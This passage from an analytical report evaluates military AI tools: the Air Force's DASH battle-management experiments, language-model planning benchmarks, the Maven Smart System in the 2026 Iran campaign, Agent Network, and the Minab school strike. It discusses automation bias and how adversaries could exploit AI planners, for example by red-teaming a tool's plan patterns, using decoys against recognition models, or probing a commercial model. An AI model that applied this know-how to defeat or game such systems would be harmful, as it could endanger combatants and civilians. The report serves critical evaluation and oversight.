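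| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's estimate | No figures |

In DASH-2, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked on what an officer called a generic "red versus blue" scenario. The speeds in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By his figures, the software was 120 times faster for a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said recommendations came sixteen times faster, and an airman put the usual time for the task at about ten minutes. Nobody has explained why these figures differ, so it seems safest to conclude only that the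 software was much faster.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather. "Hallucination" is probably the wrong word for this. The commander of the host squadron told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. A battle manager would have considered the weather without a reminder. The omission is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but it is hard to notice in a plan that looks complete.

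In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so one fault caused at least two-thirds of that tool's errors. This suggests another difference between human and software errors, since a program repeats the same mistake until somebody corrects it, while two tired officers will probably make different mistakes. An enemy who discovered such a fault could plan around it.

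The volume of output also creates work for reviewers. Two of the tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, each problem would still have 90 invalid ones. The tools rank their solutions, so the amount of checking depends on whether they rank the valid ones first. If an expert needed two minutes to check a plan for subtle errors, checking even ten would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three plans of their own.

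### What "viable" measured in DASH-3

The most widely quoted result comes from DASH-3, in which battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain and software from seven teams worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 per cent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met the same standard.

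A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the standard as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available mix of forces. The tools also had to deal with timing, routes and risk. The 97 per cent figure is therefore the share of plans that passed a feasibility check, and it does not measure how likely a plan is to succeed. A tool that sent every strike down the same corridor at the same hour could still pass the check every time.

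The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* identifies the judges or gives the scoring rules or the number of plans. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap depends on the judges' discretion, or whether they knew which plans came from software.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The Air Force has published the winner's scores but not those of the other tools. If the others did much worse, the result shows what one company achieved on these problems, and that company might not repeat it on the next set.

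Ohlund told Breaking Defense that its developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material for the software. The time of under a minute does not include this work. In a real headquarters, staff would have to repeat it whenever reports arrived in a new format. Usable data on friendly forces is hard to get, which suggests that the preparation could take far longer than computing the plan.

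The people worked under conditions that did not suit them. They had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations and one had only two years' training. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure and gave them unclassified approximations instead of the networks and performance data they knew. They also often forgot or misremembered the 20 or so pages of briefing that both they and the software had received. The software's advantage here is real, since wartime staffs also have to absorb unfamiliar documents quickly. But the 48 per cent figure is still weak evidence of how an experienced staff would perform on its own kind of problem.

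The Air Force team saw no hallucinations, and one sceptical lieutenant came to see the output as a good starting point, calling some of it "about 80% solutions". Organisers introduced the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

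In May 2026, an experiment called MASH combined three of the tasks, with one company's output becoming the next company's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Chaining tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared, the Air Force was still analysing the data and could offer only initial trends in speed and the number of options.

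### Whether an enemy reacted

The published DASH results measure how fast the tools worked, how many options they gave and whether those options were feasible. The scenarios changed as they ran, and developers met variations they had not expected, but the published accounts do not describe an enemy who saw the software's plans and changed tactics in response.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) shows in a very simple setting how much the opponent can affect a result. The experiment used a basic model of attrition and 50 artificial scenarios, each with one fixed Blue plan. Blue won 46 scenarios against a single randomly generated Red plan, but 41 when Red could generate eight plans and use the best one. Neither side used a language model.

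Even this stronger Red side did not adapt to Blue. In the benchmark, a plan's quality score depends on its own effectiveness, cost and risk, so the highest-scoring Red plan in a given set is the same whatever Blue intends to do. An enemy who studied Blue's plans might do more damage, but this experiment cannot show how much.

An experiment from Zhengzhou University in China comes closer to testing plans against an enemy that reacts. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the planning among several language-model agents. One explores routes, another assesses the situation and a third coordinates the units' actions. A later stage checks the plan against hard limits, such as the amount of ammunition. In the simulated battle, the planning side has to follow its plan exactly, while the opponent uses a separate model to predict where the most important units will go and shifts its defences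 and fire to meet them.

Against this opponent, the plans achieved 19.4 per cent more mission success and cost 41.7 per cent less than plans from a single request to a language model. The opponent was also a harder test than a traditional rule-based one, with a suppression rate 31.8 per cent higher. Both comparisons are with other software, so they do not show how the system would do against human planners. Predicting movements during one battle is also easier than working out a planner's habits over many battles. Still, the design tests the plan against an active opponent before anyone relies on it, which neither the 2024 test of COA-GPT nor the viability score in DASH-3 did.

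University research of this kind is poor evidence of what the Chinese military has in service. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Results for Chinese language models in this role are scarce and quickly go out of date. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame benchmark, tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that was considerably weaker than today's models, with rule-based functions handling part of the planning. It concluded that strategic reasoning in language models was at an early stage.

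The Air Force has begun to pay attention to the problem. During the simulation in its July 2026 sprint, the organisers changed the rules of engagement. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experimentation focused on game theory and would move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". Henley does not give viability scores or explain how the enemy behaved.

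In a stricter test, a red team would study a few dozen of a tool's past plans for patterns, then fight against new plans from the same tool. The drop in the tool's performance since the first encounter would show roughly how exploitable it is. An enemy might not even need the past plans if the tool runs on a commercial language model, because they could buy access to the same model, describe a similar situation and see what it tends to propose.

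### Language models in planning staffs

Operational-level planning involves far more reading and discussion than the problems in DASH. Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, has brought language-model agents to the planning staffs of the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* reports a 36 per cent saving in planning time. This is the vendor's own figure, from a sponsored page advertising an e-book, and the page does not explain how it was measured. A saving of that size would cut a ten-day planning effort to 6.4 days. The gain is modest compared with the speeds in DASH, and perhaps more believable, since a large staff spends much of its time in meetings and waiting for decisions from above.

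Scale AI has also published a test with much less favourable results. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step before proposing a course of action. Each of ten fictional crises came with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for a good analysis, including mistakes to avoid, and another language model graded the results. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements.

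The models found 58 per cent of the required points when one document stated them outright, but only 33 per cent when the models had to infer them. About six in ten of the failures were omissions, which are hard to notice because an officer may find nothing wrong with any sentence in the brief. The models were particularly weak at identifying what the commander would need to know later (31 per cent) and where decisions would arise (38 per cent), the parts of the analysis that prepare a headquarters for an enemy's next move.

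Each model's briefs also contained, on average, three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. More computing effort did not consistently improve the results. One provider's content filter cut off nearly all of its model's briefs on two of the ten crises mid-sentence, so a headquarters would want to test for such cutoffs before a war.

No human scores exist for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one such brief. A good staff might also fall well short of 100 per cent. Four qualified planners who graded the same sample agreed only moderately on which requirements a brief had met. Still, the results show that the models leave out much of what experts want, and that DASH-3's well-prepared data removed much of the difficulty.

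*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes officers relying on such output in a July 2025 Army War College wargame about operations in the Pacific. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of experience in earlier games. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a solution and received a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took half an hour to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

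This looks like automation bias together with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. A feasibility check like the one in DASH-3 might have caught the error, because such a check covers resource limits. It would not have helped with the second problem in the anecdote, that the team had stopped looking for other plans.

In another exercise that month, army strategists used Donovan while writing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that language models cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion goes much too far, because the students missed Taiwan as well and a single omission by a 2024 model can't establish a permanent limit. The exercise seems to support a narrower lesson, that a staff should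 not expect the software to supply what the staff has forgotten to ask about. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

### The case for a smaller headquarters

The article in War on the Rocks explains why some officers and analysts want to use these tools to shrink headquarters. Staff spend much of their time collecting data, preparing briefings and keeping running estimates, which are each section's continuously updated judgements of the situation. Software can take over a large share of this work. Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026, already turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders. A smaller headquarters would need less equipment and emit fewer radio signals, so it would be harder to find and easier to move.

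The article proposes cutting the posts that produce information and keeping experienced officers who can challenge it. Its main evidence is DASH-3, and it acknowledges the experiment's prepared data and two-week format. But DASH-3 tested how quickly software could produce options for small problems, not whether a headquarters could work with fewer people. Since a division's plans cell is already tiny, drafting courses of action faster would not by itself remove many headquarters posts. Most of the reduction would have to come from reporting, intelligence and coordination, where the published experiments offer less evidence.

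Staff cuts also remove people who can take over when a network fails or a section chief is killed. A staff that always plans with software may lose the ability to plan without it. Officers presumably learn to judge estimates partly by spending years preparing them, so if the army keeps only the experts and cuts junior posts, it will need another way to train the people who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

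An enemy could exploit a small staff without tampering with the software. Decoy formations and false signals would enter the data, the software would present them as a clear and persuasive picture, and fewer officers would have the time or knowledge to doubt it. The article recommends trying the idea in one designated headquarters first. The trial would be more informative if a red team could feed the headquarters false reports and cut its connections, and if a full-sized staff faced the same conditions for comparison.

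## The Maven Smart System in use

Unlike the planning tools in the DASH experiments, the Maven Smart System has been used heavily in a war. US forces relied on it during their 2026 campaign against Iran, in which the Pentagon says they struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Officials have published many figures on the system's speed but very few on its mistakes.

### From drone video to a command platform

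The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells the history from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The first demonstration model did little more than put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. By the end of the year, the team had installed algorithms for special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later had some success, including a raid in which an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human observers had missed, but more than half of the detections were still wrong.

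Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which shows detections from image-recognition models on a map with data from many other sources. People use the name "Maven" both for this platform and for the wider programme, which includes models from other companies, so the two are easy to confuse. The platform can be fast even when the detections it displays are inaccurate.

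In 2020 the army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, began testing Maven for choosing targets. Two years later the corps used it to send Ukraine the positions of Russian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Pentagon then spread the system through the rest of the military. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that a March 2026 memo makes Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding.

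### How a detection becomes a strike

Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road. It first appears in one of the system's feeds, which include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since. The data layer combines these sources so that an analyst can compare a radar return with a photograph of the same place. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

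Image-recognition models search the incoming pictures, and one draws a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst is supposed to check the label. The map also outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

At this stage the launcher is only an object at a location. With a few mouse clicks, an operator can move it into the target workflow, where the staff confirm what it is, decide whether they may lawfully attack it and give it a priority. The software then ranks the aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. In the public demonstrations, the user compares options for one target. The top option could still be a poor choice for the whole operation if a later target needs the same aircraft more.

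The request goes to whoever in the chain of command has authority to approve it. After approval, the software sends the order to the unit. Sensors then scan the site again so that analysts can judge the damage and store their assessment.

People therefore check the launcher at several points, but with different information. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it, while the officer who approves the strike works mostly from the output of earlier steps and may have no separate source to check it against. The map also shows a protected building only if someone has recorded it. Preliminary findings point to outdated records in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

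### What the language models do

The system gained language models through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. Users can now ask the system questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions, and develop courses of action.

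CSIS describes several tools built on the models. One answers questions about documents that a user uploads, another gives assistants access to military data, and a third lets staff build and test small functions without writing code. A fourth helps officers apply the rules on which intelligence they may release to allies. This is the kind of narrow job that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would give to language models, and it is much easier to test than interpreting an enemy's intentions.

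An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives her figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards. Both claims describe a fivefold increase, so they may well come from the same estimate, and neither comes with a definition of "processing" a target.

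If the 5,000 figure is right, it is far more than the force could use. The campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. The supply of aircraft, weapons and tankers also limits the number of strikes, and Maven does not increase that supply. The spare capacity could help a staff choose better targets, but only if someone has time to compare them.

Maven may already have switched from Anthropic's Claude to another model. During a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October 2026. Any earlier test of Maven with Claude would be weak evidence of how Maven performs with a different model.

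### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET paper on how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The figure is an obvious argument for the smaller headquarters that some officers want.

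The comparison is between a wartime organisation and a team in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Her paper is about leadership and contracting, and she says the system's operational details are not its focus. The paper gives no source for the claim and no error rate for either group. It also does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes from detection to approval, or something else.

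It is also unclear who was counted among the 2,000. A cell of that size presumably included people who collected, processed and passed on information. Maven needs such people too, but many work elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Other analysts and technicians run the satellites and maintain the recognition models. Counting only the 20 people in the room leaves all of them out. Computers, networks and commercial satellites also improved greatly between 2003 and 2023, so not all of the difference is due to AI.

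The claim implies a hundredfold gain, which can be roughly checked against Cukor's recollection that analysts before Maven spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software removed all the gathering and left the analysis unchanged, each analyst could do about 33 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.03). If it removed nine-tenths of the gathering, the gain would be about eightfold. The rest of the implied gain would have to come from faster analysis or from a difference in what the two groups did.

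In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, offers a different comparison with the Iraq war. He says roughly 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the invasion, while in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, the work was at least 1,300 times as fast per person. Sankar and Probasco may both have some basis for their numbers, since planned targets differ from urgent ones, but there is evidently no agreed measure of the work.

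The claim also became stronger when it was repeated. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency responsible for Maven's image recognition, said the small team had outperformed the Iraq cell. Probasco had written only that the team matched the cell's performance. Whitworth also presented 1,000 targeting decisions an hour as something the system could already do, whereas Probasco had described it as something army leaders hoped to achieve.

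The claim is still some evidence that shared data and a digital workflow can save a lot of labour. It only weakly supports cutting a headquarters to a hundredth of its size, because nobody has published a test in which the small team faced an enemy that hid, used decoys or cut the team's connections.

### Spread through the US military and NATO

*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command used the system by March 2026. Each of these headquarters is responsible for a region, such as the Pacific, or a function, such as space. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. At the end of March, Manson cited more than 25,000 accounts, a figure that may already have been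 out of date.

Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that the system has also spread beyond targeting into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the department was good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting logistics and supply chains. This fits Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's finding that data on friendly forces is the hardest to get.

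A single system makes it easier for headquarters to share a picture of the battlefield, but it also exposes them all to the same faults. If an enemy found camouflage that defeated one widely used recognition model, the same camouflage might work against every command that relied on that model. When each command had its own software, an enemy would have had to find several such weaknesses.

NATO bought its own version in 2025. NATO (2026) announced that this version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, meaning it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. A separate board cleared it for NATO's classified network. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reports that the alliance keeps the data on its own servers and built more than 50 applications for the system during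 2025. The system can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO depends less on one supplier than the Pentagon did.

Neither approval measures how well the system works against an opponent. Security accreditation concerns the protection of information, and NATO has not published accuracy results alongside the announcement. The alliance did test the system in several exercises. In one, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the software automated parts of the script and the opposing force's responses, which saves exercise staff a lot of work. But the exercise would be a weak test of the system's advice if the simulated enemy came from the same software, because a real enemy might do things that neither the advice nor the simulation accounted for.

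### Target numbers in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their campaign on 28 February 2026. US officials have given these cumulative totals for American strikes.

| Point in the campaign | Targets struck | Who gave the figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | US military | More than 1,000 |
| Third week | More than 6,000 | US Central Command | About 290 to 400 |
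| Day 32 | 11,000 | Trump administration | About 340 |
| Day 38 | 13,000 | Cameron Stanley | About 340 |

Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian report, carries the Central Command figure, and the later two appear in Democracy Now! and Harper. These figures fit reasonably well with each other and agree with a CSIS estimate, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* gives about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in six days, which would mean the pace dropped sharply after the first day and then recovered. Strikes and targets are also different units, since a large target can take several strikes.

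The accounts conflict much more over what Maven contributed. CSIS writes that the system helped US forces strike the first 1,000 targets. Tom's Hardware writes that it enabled the processing of 1,000 targets, and NDTV that it produced more than 1,000 options for strikes. It seems likelier that writers have attached one number to different things than that the options and the strikes both numbered about 1,000. The latter would be alarming, because it would mean that people rejected almost none of the options. Manson said that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI".

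CSIS also calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet NDTV quotes the head of Central Command saying that the campaign had doubled the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If "scale" means the number of targets, the military could already strike half as many then, far more than the tenth that CSIS's figure implies. The tenfold figure might apply only to targets that staff find and approve during the fighting. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets well in advance, so that day's total reflects how many aircraft and missiles were ready more than how fast software can find targets.

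It would be more useful to know how many targets Maven proposed, what share people rejected and what share turned out to be wrong, but the Pentagon has published none of these figures for Iran.

### What is known about accuracy

Most public accuracy figures are old. In tests reported in 2024, the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The first generation of models had an accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which takes the figures from Manson's book via The Intercept. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, wrote in March 2026 that accuracy could still drop below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape. It also listed snow, dense foliage and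 decoys as problems.

Image recognition has improved a great deal since the early tests, so these figures may badly understate the performance of current models. There appear to be no newer public figures. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance in Iran. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the evidence it presents is about speed and staffing.

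A single accuracy percentage would not show how many of the model's detections are false alarms, because that share depends on what is in the picture. Suppose 50 launchers are hidden among 9,950 other vehicles. A model that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mislabels 1 per cent of the other vehicles will mark 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. More than two-thirds of its yellow boxes will be wrong, even though it classifies about 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. If the enemy then puts out 100 decoys and the model marks 80 of them as launchers, about four boxes in five will be wrong.

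Manson described an early case in which Microsoft found detailed object labels too difficult and reduced them to "person" and "vehicle". A model with only those labels can apply them correctly every time and still not distinguish an adult from a child, or a weapon from a shopping basket.

A correct detection may also lead to the wrong decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a van ride home from work in 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha, close to the US raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers. The US military rejected his account. If he was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as a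 threat.

Soldiers can compensate for weak models when they notice the weakness. Probasco reports that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell, and that developers improved one after soldiers saw it perform poorly in changing weather. This is encouraging, but an enemy who has found a way to hide from a model will try to keep soldiers from noticing that it is failing.

Speed makes careful checking harder. One officer told Manson that he went through the algorithm's conclusions with "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a team of 20 did nothing else, making 1,000 decisions an hour would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each. That may be enough to recognise a tank in open ground, but it is hardly enough to find out who is inside a building.

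The military may also lack the records to learn from its errors. In February 2024 US forces hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said image recognition had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, that night. Central Command first told Airwars that there was no indication AI was used in that strike, and then that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85. Without a record linking each detection to the strike that followed, nobody can calculate how often the software contributed to a mistake.

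### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi has tried to study the question from outside by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival in December 2017. His article, a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, is from November 2026. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
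|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is statistically weak. The fractions in the last row imply about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and 31 after, and the difference in the share of strikes that caused harm could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 4 percentage points lower after Maven to 17 points higher.

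In 2017, President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the new rules let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Looser rules could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike, even if AI played no part.

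It is also unclear how much the troops used Maven in those two years, since they disconnected it at first. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The models should therefore have found Somalia one of the easier places to operate, but this would have made little difference if the software was disconnected.

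The casualty counts are also uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that the US command for Africa admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, while Airwars thought the true number of deaths might be many times higher. However, Airwars counts broadly. The study's two minimums total 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for all declared or likely US actions since 2007, so the study presumably includes alleged strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. Much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the quality of reporting may differ between the two periods.

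Shabibi's main conclusion is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, and the figures support that. They are also consistent with a small benefit that the looser rules outweighed. He does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, but it could plausibly have added to them without any false detections, because one of its purposes was to find more targets and every additional strike carries some risk.

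Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. After a US drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one member of the Maven team wrote that better image recognition could have saved them. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a paper from the US research organisation CNA, proposes software that watches the area around a target and alerts the crew if more people appear. This seems a good use of the technology, because a false alarm would delay a strike rather than kill someone, and testers can check the software against recorded video. But its possible benefits are not evidence that Maven, which people use mainly to find targets faster, protects civilians. To test that, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used Maven and compare them with other strikes conducted under the same rules.

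### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which adds software agents to this process. Agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each one. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists decision-making and "predictive targeting" as the first uses.

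The Pentagon says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The limit on striking is clear, but it is less clear what counts as selecting. If agents go through 4,000 detections and show a commander three options, the software has already set aside nearly everything else before the commander chooses. The commander can question those three options but is unlikely to ask about one that never appeared. Reviewers could look for wrongly excluded options by regularly examining a random sample of what the agents left out.

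Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models cannot reliably do tasks that need more computation than they perform for each word. This seems too pessimistic about agents, which can work through many steps and pass calculations to ordinary programs. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme raised a more practical worry. The official described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but called tracking how each one performs a major challenge and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

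The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing, which will matter most for predictive targeting. A forecast of where a launcher will be tomorrow must be based on where launchers have gone before. An enemy who suspects this can drive an empty launcher down the same road every night until the agents learn to expect it there, then send a loaded one by a different route.

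## How outdated data passed human review before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during morning classes. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and several years of human review had not corrected the listing, so the error required no deception by Iran.

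### A school on the target list

The school building was once part of the base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the rest and it had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore), a CNN report from March. The New York Times (2026) found that the nearby watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls were now blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

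The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had coded the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the strike coordinates from that data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the main target database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. CNN's sources said the old intelligence came from both databases, so replacing MIDB with MARS does not help much if the data in MARS is also old.

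One analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded remarks about the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The remarks never reached a commander. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one corrected the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

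Given those later reviews, the age of the data doesn't fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery in use was seven years old. If that is right, it dated from about 2019, when the building already looked like a school. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and rows for school assembly. Reviewers may have mistaken a playground for part of a barracks because the label led them to expect one.

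The target should also have had a final human check. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says this check usually happens 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that image-comparison software is available if a reviewer finds something odd. It is unclear whether a reviewer asked for that comparison, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target.

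### Warnings that commanders set aside

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that records needed re-verification, and that commanders set them aside (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). A Bulgarian report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders gave that approval for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

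Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and had not reached every fixed site. This order was reasonable for tracking locations, since targets such as launchers move, but it could miss changes in how a building was used.

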